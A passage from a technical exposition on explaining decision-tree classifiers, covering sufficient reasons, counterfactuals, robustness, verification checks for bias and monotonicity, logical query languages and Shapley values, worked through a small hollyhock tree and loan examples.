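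For the instance with all ones, a sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each pair, as well as the final feature. A subset-minimal reason therefore consists of exactly one feature from each pair plus the final feature. With ten pairs, the tree has 43 nodes over 21 features, and there are 2^10 = 1,024 subset-minimal reasons, each with 11 features. With 100 pairs, the tree has 403 nodes and there are about 10^30 such reasons. They all have the same size, so asking only for the smallest ones does not shorten the list.

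Shallow trees can have the same problem. Audemard and colleagues consider a complete tree in which every node tests a different feature and each of the lowest tests leads to one leaf of each class. A reason for such a tree either includes the root's feature and a reason for the subtree that the instance enters, or omits the root's feature and combines one reason from each subtree. If each subtree has s reasons, the whole tree has s + s². The number of reasons is 1 at depth 1, then 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 at depths 2 to 6, and more than ten trillion at depth 7.

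The second way requires both subtrees to give the instance the same class. Audemard and colleagues state their bound for every instance, but it holds only when the subtrees agree. If every subtree that branches off the path gives the other class, the path is the only reason.

An instance can also have a very large number of sufficient reasons in a trained tree. Audemard and colleagues trained trees on 90 data sets with a standard algorithm and no limit on depth. One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, some of which differed in many pixels. The median number of reasons per instance was 10,387 for a data set on criminal recidivism, where the trees had almost 14,000 nodes, and 16 for another data set, where they had about 1,200.

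Audemard and colleagues counted the reasons by translating the collections into a formula and compiling it into a form that supports counting. The compiled form can be exponentially large, but the median time was at most one second on 87 of the 90 data sets. On the other three, many instances exceeded the 100-second limit.

A program can also produce the reasons one at a time. Izza and colleagues describe a method that calls a SAT solver once for each new reason. The solver looks for a set of features that includes at least one from every collection and does not contain any reason already found. In theory, other algorithms can find each new reason in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than polynomial time, but Izza and colleagues cite evidence that SAT solvers do better in practice.

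### Features in every reason, and features in none

When an instance has billions of reasons, a single one may be a poor guide to the rest. Audemard and colleagues propose to summarise them by sorting the features into groups. A feature is necessary for an instance if it occurs in every subset-minimal sufficient reason, relevant if it occurs in at least one, and irrelevant if it occurs in none. A program can determine all three groups in polynomial time without listing any reasons:

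1. Form the collection for each leaf of the other class.
2. Delete every collection that contains another one as a proper subset.
3. The features in the remaining collections are the relevant ones. A feature that forms a collection by itself is necessary.

For the plant (1,1,0,0), the collections are {x1}, {x2} and {x2, x3}. The last contains {x2}, so we discard it. This leaves {x1} and {x2}, so x1 and x2 are both necessary, and x3 and x4 are irrelevant. For (1,1,1,1), no collection contains another, so all four features are relevant, but only x1 is necessary.

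The deletions do not change the reasons, because any set that meets the smaller collection also meets the larger one. Every remaining feature occurs in some reason. To show this, we choose a feature from a remaining collection C and fix it together with all the features outside C. This set meets every other remaining collection, since none of them lies entirely inside C. If we delete features until the set is subset-minimal, the chosen feature must stay, because it is the only feature in the set that belongs to C.

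The second step compares the collections with each other, so the running time is roughly quadratic in the size of the tree. In experiments by Audemard and colleagues, one digit image had 19,115,685 reasons, with 6 necessary and 94 relevant pixels. For trees that distinguish fours from nines, the median reason had 22 pixels. The median image had 9 necessary and 91 relevant pixels, out of about 268 that the tree used.

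A finer measure is the share of reasons that contain a feature, which Audemard and colleagues call its explanatory importance. For (1,1,1,1), x1 has an importance of 1 and the other three features have 1/2 each. Computing this measure requires counting the reasons, so it is not guaranteed to be fast.

The distinction between relevant and necessary features matters when whoever gives the explanation has an interest in its content. Suppose a bank's tree tests whether an applicant lives in a certain district, and this feature is relevant to a refusal but not necessary. If the bank's program tries to delete the district first, it will succeed, because the other features suffice. The applicant then receives a correct, subset-minimal reason that omits the district, although other such reasons include it.

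To rule this out, a regulator can check that the district is irrelevant to the refusal. But a feature that is irrelevant to one instance may be relevant to another, so the check covers only that applicant. Heart-shaped leaves, for example, are irrelevant to the classification of (1,0,1,1) but appear in one of the two reasons for (1,1,1,1).

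## Finding the smallest change that alters a decision, and other distance questions

An applicant can learn from a sufficient reason which facts were enough for a refusal, but not what would have reversed it. A counterfactual, the nearest instance of the other class, shows what would have. For any classifier, a program can search for a counterfactual by trying every change to one feature, then every change to two, and so on, but with 100 features there are about 75 million ways to choose five. For a decision tree, a program can find the counterfactual in a single pass over the nodes.

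### From the leaves to the root

The procedure gives each node a value, which is the smallest number of features we have to change for the instance to get from that node to a leaf of the other class:

1. Give each leaf of the other class the value 0 and each leaf of the instance's own class the value infinity.
2. At each inner node, add 1 to the value of the child on the branch that contradicts the instance, and nothing to the other child's value. The node gets the smaller of the two results.

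If node u tests feature xi and has the children u0 (for xi = 0) and u1 (for xi = 1), the rule is

d(u) = min(d(u0) + [xi = 1], d(u1) + [xi = 0]),

where a bracket is 1 if the instance satisfies the condition inside it and 0 otherwise. The root's value is the distance to the nearest instance of the other class. For two positive plants in the hollyhock tree, the values are as follows, with the 0-branch first in each pair:

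| Node | For (1,1,1,1) | For (1,0,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| x4 | min(0 + 1, ∞) = 1 | min(0 + 1, ∞) = 1 |
| x3 | min(0 + 1, 1) = 1 | min(0 + 1, 1) = 1 |
| x2 | min(1 + 1, ∞) = 2 | min(1, ∞ + 1) = 1 |
| x1 | min(0 + 1, 2) = 1 | min(0 + 1, 1) = 1 |

For (1,1,1,1), the minimum at the root comes from the 0-branch, so the only counterfactual is (0,1,1,1), the same plant without deciduous foliage. For (1,0,1,1), the two branches tie at x1 and again at x3, so there are three counterfactuals, all at distance 1: (0,0,1,1), (1,0,0,1) and (1,0,1,0).

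The rule never counts the same change twice, because no path tests a feature twice. Barceló and colleagues prove that the rule is also correct for free binary decision diagrams and takes linear time.

A leaf's position in the tree is a poor guide to how many changes are needed to reach it. The plant (1,0,1,1) ends at the lowest test, and the leaf next to its own is one change away. But *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020), which describes a system that answers users' counterfactual questions about a decision tree, points out that a leaf far away in the tree may also need only one change. In the example, the leaf for x1 = 0 hangs directly from the root and is also one change away.

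### Why counterfactuals are easier than smallest reasons

The collections from the previous section give the same answer. Each one holds the features on which the instance disagrees with the path to a leaf of the other class, so changing exactly those features takes the instance to that leaf. The distance to the nearest counterfactual is therefore the size of the smallest collection. For (1,1,1,1), the smallest collection is {x1}, so the distance is 1.

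A program can find a smallest collection by looking through a list with one entry per leaf. A sufficient reason, however, must contain a feature from every collection on that list, and finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard.

The larger collections can also be useful. Ordyniak and colleagues define a contrastive explanation as a set of features such that changing some or all of them can change the instance's class. On a tree, the subset-minimal contrastive explanations are exactly the collections that contain no smaller collection. One of them for (1,1,1,1) is {x2, x3}, because the plant would change class if it lost both its heart-shaped leaves and its large flowers, but not if it lost only one of them. An instance has at most one subset-minimal contrastive explanation per leaf of the other class, but it can have billions of sufficient reasons.

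A feature that forms a collection by itself is necessary, and changing it alone alters the decision. The features x1, x3 and x4 give the three counterfactuals of (1,0,1,1), so they are also its necessary features.

### Listing every counterfactual

After the pass from the leaves to the root, a program can list all counterfactuals by walking back down the tree. At each node, it follows the branch that gave the minimum, or both branches if they tie. At each leaf it reaches, it records one instance with the values on the path and the original values for all other features.

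Every branch the search follows leads to at least one answer, and different leaves give different instances. Since no path has more than n tests, the delay between consecutive answers is at most proportional to n.

Audemard and colleagues warn that an instance can have exponentially many counterfactuals. This is true of classifiers in general, but on a decision tree an instance has at most one counterfactual per leaf. If a classifier is positive when at least 10 of its 20 features are 1, the all-zeros instance has 184,756 counterfactuals, one for each choice of ten features. A perceptron can represent this classifier with 20 weights and a threshold, but a decision tree needs at least 184,756 positive leaves.

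### Keeping as few ones as possible

A pass over the tree with different weights also finds a minimum-cardinality explanation, which is an instance of the same class with as few 1s as possible and no 1 where the original instance has a 0. Leaves of that class get weight 0 and all other leaves get infinity. The 0-branch of a test has weight 0. The 1-branch has weight 1 if the feature is 1 in the original instance, and infinity if it is 0. Features not tested on the chosen path are set to 0.

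For (1,1,1,1), the values at x4, x3, x2 and x1 are 1, 2, 1 and 2. The minimum at x2 comes from the branch for heart-shaped leaves, so the explanation keeps x1 and x2 and sets the rest to 0, giving (1,1,0,0). For (1,0,1,1), the branch for heart-shaped leaves has value infinity, and the explanation is the plant itself. If several explanations tie, the program can list them with the same walk as before.

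Audemard and colleagues base their proof on a general recurrence for finding an instance of least total weight. The printed recurrence adds a feature's weight on both branches of a test, but it should add the weight only on the 1-branch. For the hollyhock tree with all weights equal to 1, it gives a minimum weight of 1 among the negative instances, but the correct minimum is 0 because (0,0,0,0) is negative. The corrected recurrence can still be computed in polynomial time, so the query remains tractable.

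### Two meanings of "minimum"

The features set to one in (1,1,0,0) are x1 and x2, which also form the smallest sufficient reason for (1,1,1,1). Shih and colleagues prove that this match always occurs for monotone classifiers, in which changing a zero to a one never turns a positive instance negative. (For negative instances, the result depends on their convention of keeping as few zeros as possible.) Because the hollyhock classifier is monotone, it can't be used to show how the two notions differ.

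Minimum-cardinality explanations and sufficient reasons can differ even on a tree with two features, a and b. Suppose the tree returns class 1 when a and b are equal. The only sufficient reason for the decision on (1,1) contains both features, since changing either one alone changes the class. The minimum-cardinality explanation is (0,0), which has no ones, so it seems to suggest that no feature is responsible. It shows only that one other instance has the same class, while a sufficient reason guarantees the class however the remaining features are set.

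Minimum-cardinality explanations for decision trees can be found in polynomial time, while minimum sufficient reasons are NP-hard to find. These results are consistent because the two problems are different, despite the shared word "minimum". The two notions coincide when a tree computes a monotone function, so a program can find a smallest sufficient reason for any such tree in polynomial time.

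### The farthest member of a class

To find the greatest distance from a prototype to another member of its class, we maximise instead of minimising:

1. Give each leaf of the prototype's class the number of features that its path does not test, since all of these can differ from the prototype. Give the other leaves minus infinity.
2. At each inner node, add 1 to the value of the child on the branch that contradicts the prototype, and keep the larger of the two results.

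From (1,1,1,1), the leaf for x1 = x2 = 1 has two untested features and no contradicted tests, so its maximum distance is 2. The other positive leaf has no untested features and one contradicted test, so its maximum distance is 1. The farthest hollyhock is therefore (1,1,0,0), at distance 2.

A large distance is often unavoidable on trees, so it is a weak warning sign. If a tree over 100 features has a positive leaf after three tests, every positive prototype has a distance of at least 97, because the 97 features the path does not test can all differ. The distance is more informative if the user counts only features that should matter for the class.

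In *Even-if Explanations* (2024), Alfano, Greco and colleagues use the same maximum for a different purpose. They define a semifactual as an instance of the same class at the greatest distance from the original. In their example, a company rejects only applicants who want a part-time job and at least $5,000 a month. Someone who applies for a full-time, on-site job and asks for less than $5,000 would be accepted even if they worked remotely and asked for at least $5,000, or worked remotely and part-time.

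Both semifactuals differ from the application in two features, and Alfano and colleagues let users state which features they would rather change. They show that finding the maximum on trees takes polynomial time, both without preferences and with a restricted class of them.

A semifactual can make a decision seem more stable than it is, because it describes only one instance. The plant (0,1,1,1) is not a hollyhock, and neither is (1,0,0,0), which differs from it in all four features, the greatest possible distance. Yet changing the first plant's foliage alone would make it a hollyhock. Someone who wants to know which features can vary freely needs a sufficient reason.

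### Numbers, boxes and robustness

With numeric features, the question becomes how far a value has to move. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) gives a small example, a tree that refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. Four paths lead to approval:

| Path to approval | What would have to change |
|---|---|
| age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | income, by just over 100 |
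| age above 17 and at most 25, other job | job |
| age above 25, other job, income at most 1,500 | age, by just over 3 years, and job |
| age above 25, income above 1,500 | age, by just over 3 years, and income, by just over 700 |

The first two paths each need one change. Whether a small raise is a smaller change than a new job depends on how we weigh them.

The Boolean procedure has to be adapted for numeric trees, because a path may test the same feature several times. If a path requires an income above 900 and later one above 1,500, an income of 800 fails both tests, but raising it by just over 700 satisfies both. Counting each failed test separately would count this change twice.

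*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by treating each leaf as a box with one interval for each feature. At the root, every interval covers all numbers. Each test splits one interval at the test's threshold, and each child gets one part. An instance reaches a leaf exactly when all its values lie in the leaf's intervals.

Moving an instance into a box requires shifting each feature value that lies outside the box's interval for that feature to the nearest end of the interval. Values already inside need no change. Chen and colleagues take the largest of these changes as the distance to the box. The smallest distance to any box of another class is the exact robustness of the tree at that instance, meaning that no smaller disturbance can alter the decision, even if it affects all features at once.

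Suppose the clerk's job stays fixed, and we divide differences in age by 50 years and differences in income by 5,000 to make them comparable. The first path then requires a change of 0.02 in income. The fourth requires changes of 0.06 in age and 0.14 in income, so its distance is the larger of these, 0.14. The exact robustness is therefore 0.02, and the refusal stands if age changes by less than one year and income by less than 100.

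Computing all the boxes takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. Chen and colleagues reduce this to the number of nodes alone by updating the largest change at each step down the tree, since each test affects only one interval. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) notes that the slower bound holds for a family of distances that includes the sum of the changes and Euclidean distance. In an ensemble, the boxes of different trees overlap and the problem becomes NP-complete. Khouna (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, still answers it exactly in milliseconds on several real data sets after converting the ensemble into a single set of boxes.

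The same calculation produces numeric counterfactuals, because moving to the nearest point in the nearest box is the smallest change that alters the decision. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, point out that finding counterfactuals is formally the same problem as finding adversarial examples, small changes meant to trick a classifier. They search leaf by leaf and keep the best result. On ordinary trees for six data sets, the average time per instance was at most 140 milliseconds. An earlier method, which its developers claimed was optimal for single trees, found much larger changes. For images of handwritten digits, its average distance was 1.48, compared with 0.04 for the exact search.

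Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also state that, on ordinary trees, minimising the sum of the changes gives the same counterfactual as minimising the sum of their squares. This is true within a single box, but the two measures can have different nearest boxes. Suppose one box requires a change of 3 in one feature and another requires a change of 2 in each of two features. The first box is nearer by the sum of the changes (3 against 4), but the second is nearer by the sum of their squares (8 against 9).

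### Changes that nobody can make

The nearest counterfactual may require a change that an applicant cannot make, such as becoming younger. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada give an example from census data, in which an oblique tree predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each test in an oblique tree compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. For a 25-year-old machine operator with a low predicted income, the nearest counterfactual changed his race, native country and capital loss.

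This counterfactual is useless as advice but valuable to an auditor. Every change in a nearest counterfactual is necessary, because leaving out an unnecessary change would give a nearer counterfactual. So if only the other two features changed, the classifier would still predict a low income for the man. Its prediction therefore depends on race in this part of the input space.

For advice, we can rule out such changes by making them add infinity to the distance. In the Boolean procedure, each feature can have its own amount to add when it changes, instead of 1, and that amount can depend on the direction of the change. For the feature "over 40", changing 1 to 0 adds infinity, because age cannot decrease. This doesn't make the procedure slower. If x1 is fixed for the plant (1,1,1,1), the root's value rises from 1 to 2, and the counterfactuals are (1,0,0,1) and (1,0,1,0). For numeric features,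 a program can narrow each box to the permitted values before it measures the distance.

If the root's value is infinite, no permitted change alters the decision. If some features are fixed and all others are free, the root's value is infinite exactly when the fixed features form a sufficient reason. A regulator can therefore use restriction to check whether an applicant could have obtained the loan without changing, say, age or place of birth.

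The Boolean procedure can fail on features with several categories. If each job has its own yes/no feature, changing jobs means turning one feature off and another on, but the procedure may do only the first. On ordinary trees, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada avoid this by trying each category and keeping the closest one that fits the leaf. They warn against treating the yes/no features as continuous numbers and rounding afterward, because the rounded instance may not belong to the desired class.

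Even when some features are fixed, the nearest counterfactual may not be sensible advice. With race, native country and sex fixed, the nearest counterfactual for the machine operator had a different education, a spouse in the armed forces and a working week of 39 hours instead of 40. The calculation is exact for the classifier, but it does not show that working less would raise anyone's income.

One way to get realistic counterfactuals is to search only among the people in the data. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tested this with oblique trees, and the distances were usually much larger than without this restriction. On a credit data set, the search found no counterfactual for any of the tested people once 7% of the features had to stay the same.

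## Checking the behaviour of a whole tree

A counterfactual that changes only an applicant's race proves that race can affect a tree's decisions. But finding no such counterfactual for a hundred applicants doesn't prove that race never matters, because one may exist for another applicant. Verification queries cover all 2^n instances. On a decision tree, a program can answer the queries below by examining the leaves one at a time or in pairs.

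### Mandatory and forbidden features

A feature value is mandatory for a class if every instance of the class has it, and forbidden if none does. To check whether x1 = 1 is mandatory for the positive class, we restrict the tree to x1 = 0 and look for a positive leaf. In the hollyhock tree, only a negative leaf remains, so every hollyhock has deciduous foliage. Restricting the tree to x2 = 0 leaves the positive leaf below x4, so heart-shaped leaves are not mandatory. To check whether a value is forbidden, we restrict the tree to that value and again look for a positive leaf.

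Each check takes linear time. We can also find all mandatory values together, because a value is mandatory exactly when it occurs on every path to a leaf of the class. If one of these paths doesn't test a feature, instances with either value of that feature can reach its leaf, so neither value is mandatory. The two positive paths of the hollyhock tree share only x1 = 1, and the three negative paths have no value in common.

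A feature can be necessary for one instance without being mandatory for the class. Heart-shaped leaves are necessary for (1,1,0,0), but (1,0,1,1) is a hollyhock without them. Audemard and colleagues note that every subset-minimal sufficient reason contains all the features mandatory for the class. If a bank's tree approves only applicants with a stable job, every sufficient reason for an approval therefore includes having a stable job.

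### Irrelevant and monotone features

A feature is irrelevant to a class if changing it alone never takes an instance out of the class. With only two classes, a feature that is irrelevant to one is also irrelevant to the other, because we can reverse any change that moves an instance between them.

A tree can't depend on a feature that it doesn't test. But it may test a feature at the root and then compute the same function in both branches, perhaps with the later tests in a different order. The feature is then irrelevant, although this may be hard to see from a drawing. To find out, a program can:

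1. Restrict the tree to xi = 0 and, separately, to xi = 1.
2. Look for two leaves of different classes, one in each restricted tree, whose paths are compatible. Two paths are compatible if no feature has the value 0 on one and 1 on the other.

If such a pair exists, we can choose values for the other features that satisfy both paths, and changing xi then changes the class. If no such pair exists, the two restricted trees compute the same function, so xi is irrelevant.

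A feature is monotone for the positive class if raising it from 0 to 1 never takes an instance out of that class. The search is the same, except that it looks only for pairs with a positive leaf under xi = 0 and a negative leaf under xi = 1.

For large flowers (x3), the restricted hollyhock trees have these leaves:

| Restriction | Paths to positive leaves | Paths to negative leaves |
|---|---|---|
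| x3 = 0 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | x1 = 0 |
| | | x1 = 1, x2 = 0 |
| x3 = 1 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | x1 = 0 |
| | x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x4 = 1 | x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x4 = 0 |

The only positive path under x3 = 0 conflicts with one negative path under x3 = 1 on x1 and with the other on x2, so larger flowers never stop the tree from classifying a plant as a hollyhock. But x3 is still relevant, because the negative path x1 = 1, x2 = 0 under x3 = 0 is compatible with the positive path x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x4 = 1 under x3 = 1. The plants (1,0,0,1) and (1,0,1,1) follow these two paths and differ only in x3, yet the tree classifies the first as negative and the second as positive.

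A tree with L leaves has at most L² pairs of leaves to compare, and each comparison takes at most about n steps. A tree with 1,000 leaves has at most a million pairs.

A program can check every feature in one pass through the L(L − 1)/2 pairs of leaves, so this need not take n times as long as checking one feature. Two instances that differ only in xi follow the same route until the tree tests xi, and then separate. A counterexample for xi is therefore a pair of leaves whose paths separate at a test of xi and conflict on no other feature. Any two leaves separate at exactly one node, so each pair needs checking for only one feature. In the hollyhock tree, six of the ten pairs have different classes, and each of these six conflicts on a single feature. All four features occur among these conflicts, so none is irrelevant, and all are monotone because the value 1 is always on the positive path.

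### Comparing two trees

The same search shows whether two trees are equivalent, that is, whether they classify every instance alike. They are equivalent exactly when no two compatible leaves, one from each tree, have different classes. For the nine-node and eleven-node hollyhock trees, this means checking at most 5 × 6 = 30 pairs of leaves. Counting the disagreements, as described earlier, would also answer the question, but this search can stop at the first disagreement and return it as an example.

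A bank that replaces its tree may care only whether the new tree refuses anyone the old one approved. It can check this by looking for a positive leaf of the old tree that is compatible with a negative leaf of the new one.

This search doesn't carry over to free binary decision diagrams, because they can have too many paths to compare in pairs.

### Testing a loan model

Audemard and colleagues give a natural requirement for loans: if a bank grants a loan to someone without a high income, it should not refuse the same person with a higher one. Coste-Marquis and Marquis (2023), in *Rectifying Binary Classifiers*, describe a loan model that we can test against this requirement. It approves customers with a high income who have not repaid an earlier loan, and customers with a low income who have debts. As a tree, it looks like this:

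```
low income
├─ no:  repaid an earlier loan
│       ├─ no:  approve
│       └─ yes: refuse
└─ yes: has debts
        ├─ no:  refuse
        └─ yes: approve
```

The path to approval for low incomes requires debts, and the path to refusal for high incomes requires a repaid loan. Because these paths conflict only on income, a customer with debts and a repaid loan gets the new loan on a low income but not on a high one, so the model fails the test.

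Coste-Marquis and Marquis also show how to correct such a model. In their example, a bank employee has two rules: grant the loan if the customer has a low income and no debts, and refuse it if the customer has not repaid an earlier loan. If the rules are also written as a decision tree, a program can build a corrected tree in polynomial time. The program changes the original tree's decisions only where the rules require it, and keeps them where the rules contradict each other.

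Of the eight possible customers, the corrected model approves exactly those with a low income and a repaid loan. Every customer it approves would now be rejected if they earned more. The correction follows the employee's rules, but those rules did not include the requirement about income. They could not have included it directly, because each rule applies to a single customer and monotonicity compares two. A bank should therefore repeat its checks after correcting a model.

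### Protected attributes and proxies

*Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) defines a model as biased if two instances that differ only in protected features, such as gender, age and marital status, receive different classes. To check a tree for bias, a program can look for a positive leaf and a negative leaf whose paths conflict only on protected features. From such a pair, it can construct two applicants, one approved and one refused, who differ only in those features.

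If no such pair exists, we have proved that changing only someone's protected attributes never changes the decision. The proof covers every combination of feature values, including those missing from any test data.

A tree can treat ethnic groups unequally even if ethnicity is irrelevant to its decisions, because another feature can be correlated with ethnicity. Suppose 80% of one ethnic group and 10% of everyone else live in a certain district, and a tree refuses everyone from that district and approves everyone else. Ethnicity is irrelevant to this tree and may not even be one of its features, yet the tree approves 20% of the group and 90% of everyone else. To detect this difference, we need data on where the members of each group live as well as the tree itself.

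A failed check shows that the tree depends on a protected feature for at least one combination of the other features, but it doesn't show how many real applicants have that combination.

### When features constrain one another

Some counterexamples describe people who cannot exist. The following tree tests whether an applicant is married and uses two yes/no features for income in thousands:

```
married
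├─ no:  income above 30
│       ├─ no:  refuse
│       └─ yes: approve
└─ yes: income above 50
        ├─ yes: approve
        └─ no:  income above 30
                ├─ no:  refuse
                └─ yes: approve
```

This tree approves every real applicant with an income above 30 and refuses the rest, whether or not they are married. The first refusal requires an income of at most 30, and the first approval for married applicants requires an income above 50. The Boolean check treats these two conditions as separate features, so it does not detect that they conflict. It therefore wrongly reports that marriage matters and gives an impossible counterexample, an applicant whose income is above 50 but not above 30.

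For numeric features, we can avoid this error by recording an interval for each feature on each path, as in the boxes of the previous section. Two paths are then compatible only if their intervals overlap. The incomes "at most 30" and "above 50" don't overlap, so the false counterexample disappears. To test monotonicity in income, we look for two leaves whose intervals overlap for all other features, with some income in the approval leaf lower than some income in the refusal leaf. There are still at most L² pairs to check.

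Categories can cause the opposite error. Suppose each job has its own yes/no feature (a one-hot code). Changing only one of these features leaves the applicant with no job or two jobs. If we exclude such impossible inputs and change one feature at a time, we find no counterexample, even if the tree decides by job alone. We have to let all the job features change together, for example by treating the whole group as the protected set. For any other one-hot group, two paths are compatible if they allow at least one category in common.

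The checks can also stay polynomial under some logical constraints. For each pair of leaves, a program must decide whether the features outside the paths can take values that make both instances possible. This is easy if every constraint involves at most two features, as in "income above 50 implies income above 30", or if all the constraints are Horn clauses, the restricted formulas that Izza and colleagues used for sufficient reasons. It is also easy if the constraint is a decision tree that separates possible from impossible inputs. The program then searches for compatible combinations of two leaves from the classifier and two from the constraint.

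With arbitrary constraints on the inputs, the checks become NP-hard even for a tree with three nodes. Take a tree that tests one feature z and returns its value as the class, and let the constraint be any formula over the other features. If some input satisfies the formula, changing z changes that input's class without violating the constraint. If no input satisfies it, z is trivially irrelevant because no input is possible. Checking whether z is irrelevant therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable.

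Two kinds of constraint that are easy separately can also be hard together. A one-hot code with three categories can represent the colour of a vertex in a graph, and two-feature constraints can forbid neighbouring vertices from sharing a colour. Checking whether any input satisfies all the constraints then amounts to checking whether the graph can be coloured with three colours, which is NP-complete.

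Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, work out how constraints affect explanations of single decisions. They treat a classifier as undefined on impossible inputs, so a sufficient reason only has to guarantee the class for possible ones. This can make reasons shorter. For example, if doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, "the patient takes A and not B" can be shortened to "the patient takes A".

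Gorji and Rubin compute these reasons for a positive decision by replacing the classifier with the formula "if the input is possible, then the classifier is positive" and applying the usual methods. The replacement takes polynomial time if the representation allows two formulas to be combined in this way. When the classifier and the constraint are both trees, a program can replace each leaf of the constraint tree that marks inputs as possible with a copy of the classifier, and label the other leaves positive.

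The same replacement would give wrong answers about whether a feature is irrelevant, because it makes every impossible input positive. Changing a feature could then turn a possible negative instance into an impossible positive one, which would look like a real change of class. Checks that compare two inputs must therefore require both to be possible.

### Languages for combining checks

Users can state their questions in a logical language instead of writing a new program for each check. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* introduces one such language, FOIL (first-order interpretability logic). Its variables stand for partial instances, and it has two basic predicates. The first is true if an instance is complete and positive. The second is true if one partial instance can be turned into another by filling in open features. Users combine these with "and", "or",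 "not", "for all" and "there exists". For example, they can ask whether a bank's model could ever accept someone who is married and has no children.

How hard it is to answer queries in a language depends mainly on how the language uses "for all" and "there exists". On decision trees, FOIL queries that only test whether suitable instances exist can be answered in polynomial time. FOIL as a whole is much harder. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, some fixed FOIL query on trees is at least as hard as every problem on that level.

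The difficulty comes from alternating "there exists" with "for all". Suppose a loan applicant can control some features and wants to know whether some setting of them makes the tree approve the loan whatever the other features are. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove in *ExplAIner* that this type of question is NP-complete on decision trees.

FOIL also has a gap in what it can express. It can define subset-minimal sufficient reasons but not minimum ones, because it cannot compare the numbers of features in two sets. The 2023 paper adds a predicate for this comparison and restricts the logic to keep its cost under control. The results for decision trees are:

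| Language | Main restriction | Cost of a fixed query on a tree |
|---|---|---|
| FOIL | None | Can be hard for any chosen level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| DT-FOIL | "For all" and "there exists" range only over nodes and leaves of the tree, except in conditions that don't involve the model | Polynomial |
| Q-DT-FOIL | Adds "for all" and "there exists" over all partial instances, without alternation | A fixed number of calls to a SAT solver |
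| OPT-DT-FOIL | Finds a best answer to a DT-FOIL query under a chosen order | A polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver |

DT-FOIL can express the search over pairs of leaves. Arenas and colleagues use it to define a determinant feature set, whose values always determine the class. A set qualifies if every positive path conflicts with every negative path on at least one of its features. Changing the features outside the set, even together, then never changes the class. For a tree with 500 leaves that recognises the handwritten digit 1, they found that pixels around the centre of the image form such a set, so cropping the borders would not affect the tree's decisions.

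Q-DT-FOIL can also express minimum sufficient reasons, but its guarantee applies only to checking a proposed answer. For some queries, a polynomial number of solver calls is not enough to find an answer unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, which most researchers consider unlikely. Arenas and colleagues therefore introduced OPT-DT-FOIL, whose solver finds one answer, then keeps searching for a better one until none exists.

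The paper's program takes seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. It covers all the queries in the paper but not the whole language. Some conditions can be checked in polynomial time in theory, but checking them relies on a procedure whose constant factor is too large for practical use.

The 2026 language, ExplAIner, also works on models other than trees. A fixed query needs a fixed number of solver calls on any type of model for which a program can quickly decide whether all completions of a partial instance are positive, and whether all are negative. This includes certain Boolean circuits that have no list of leaves to search. Checking whether a feature is irrelevant takes polynomial time on a tree, but on such a circuit ExplAIner guarantees only that the check takes a fixed number of solver calls.

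## Sharing a decision among the features with Shapley values

A sufficient reason either includes a feature or leaves it out, but many users want a number for how much each feature contributed to the decision. The most common way to get such numbers comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint profit among the players of a game, and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies this rule to features that jointly produce a prediction.

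### Revealing the features one at a time

If all 16 instances are equally likely, the hollyhock tree's average prediction is 5/16. Suppose we learn the features of the plant (1,1,1,1) one by one. In the order x1, x2, x3, x4, the average prediction over the instances still possible rises from 5/16 to 5/8, then to 1, and stays there. In this order x1 contributes 5/16, x2 contributes 3/8, and the other two contribute nothing. In the reverse order, x4 contributes 1/16, x3 contributes 1/8, x2 contributes nothing, and x1 contributes 1/2. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all 24 orders.

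For n features, the formula for feature i is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S of features without i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The value function v(S) is the conditional expectation of the prediction, that is, the average prediction over all instances that agree with the given one on S.

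For (1,1,1,1), the Shapley values are 83/192 for x1, 27/192 for x2, and 11/192 each for x3 and x4. They add up to 132/192, or 11/16, which is the gap between the prediction, 1, and the average, 5/16. Shapley values always add up to this gap, because the features' contributions add up to it in every order.

On a tree, we can compute any single v(S) quickly by restriction and counting. The difficulty is the number of sets S, about 10^30 for 100 features.

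### Grouping the sets by size

The weight in the formula depends only on the size of S, so for each size we need only the total of v(S) over all sets of that size. If the features are independent, a program can compute these totals leaf by leaf.

For a given set S, a positive leaf adds to v(S) the probability that an instance reaches it. This probability is a product with one factor per test on the path. The factor is 1/2 if the feature is not in S. If it is in S, the factor is 1 when the instance agrees with the path and 0 when it does not. To cover all sets at once, we give each feature a small polynomial in which z marks that the feature is in S:

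| Feature | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| On the path, instance agrees | 1/2 + z |
| On the path, instance disagrees | 1/2 |
| Not on the path | 1 + z |

In the product of these polynomials, the coefficient of z^k is what the leaf adds to the total for sets of size k.

To find the value of x1, we restrict the tree to x1 = 1 and to x1 = 0 and apply this method to the other three features. With x1 = 0 there is no positive leaf, so all totals are 0. With x1 = 1 there are two positive leaves, which give

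(1/2 + z)(1 + z)² + 1/2 (1/2 + z)² = 5/8 + 5/2 z + 3z² + z³.

If x1 is unknown, the average prediction lies halfway between those of the two restricted trees. Learning that x1 = 1 therefore contributes half the difference between them:

| Size of S | Total for x1 = 1 | Half the difference | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/8 | 5/16 | 1/4 | 15/192 |
| 1 | 5/2 | 5/4 | 1/12 | 20/192 |
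| 2 | 3 | 3/2 | 1/12 | 24/192 |
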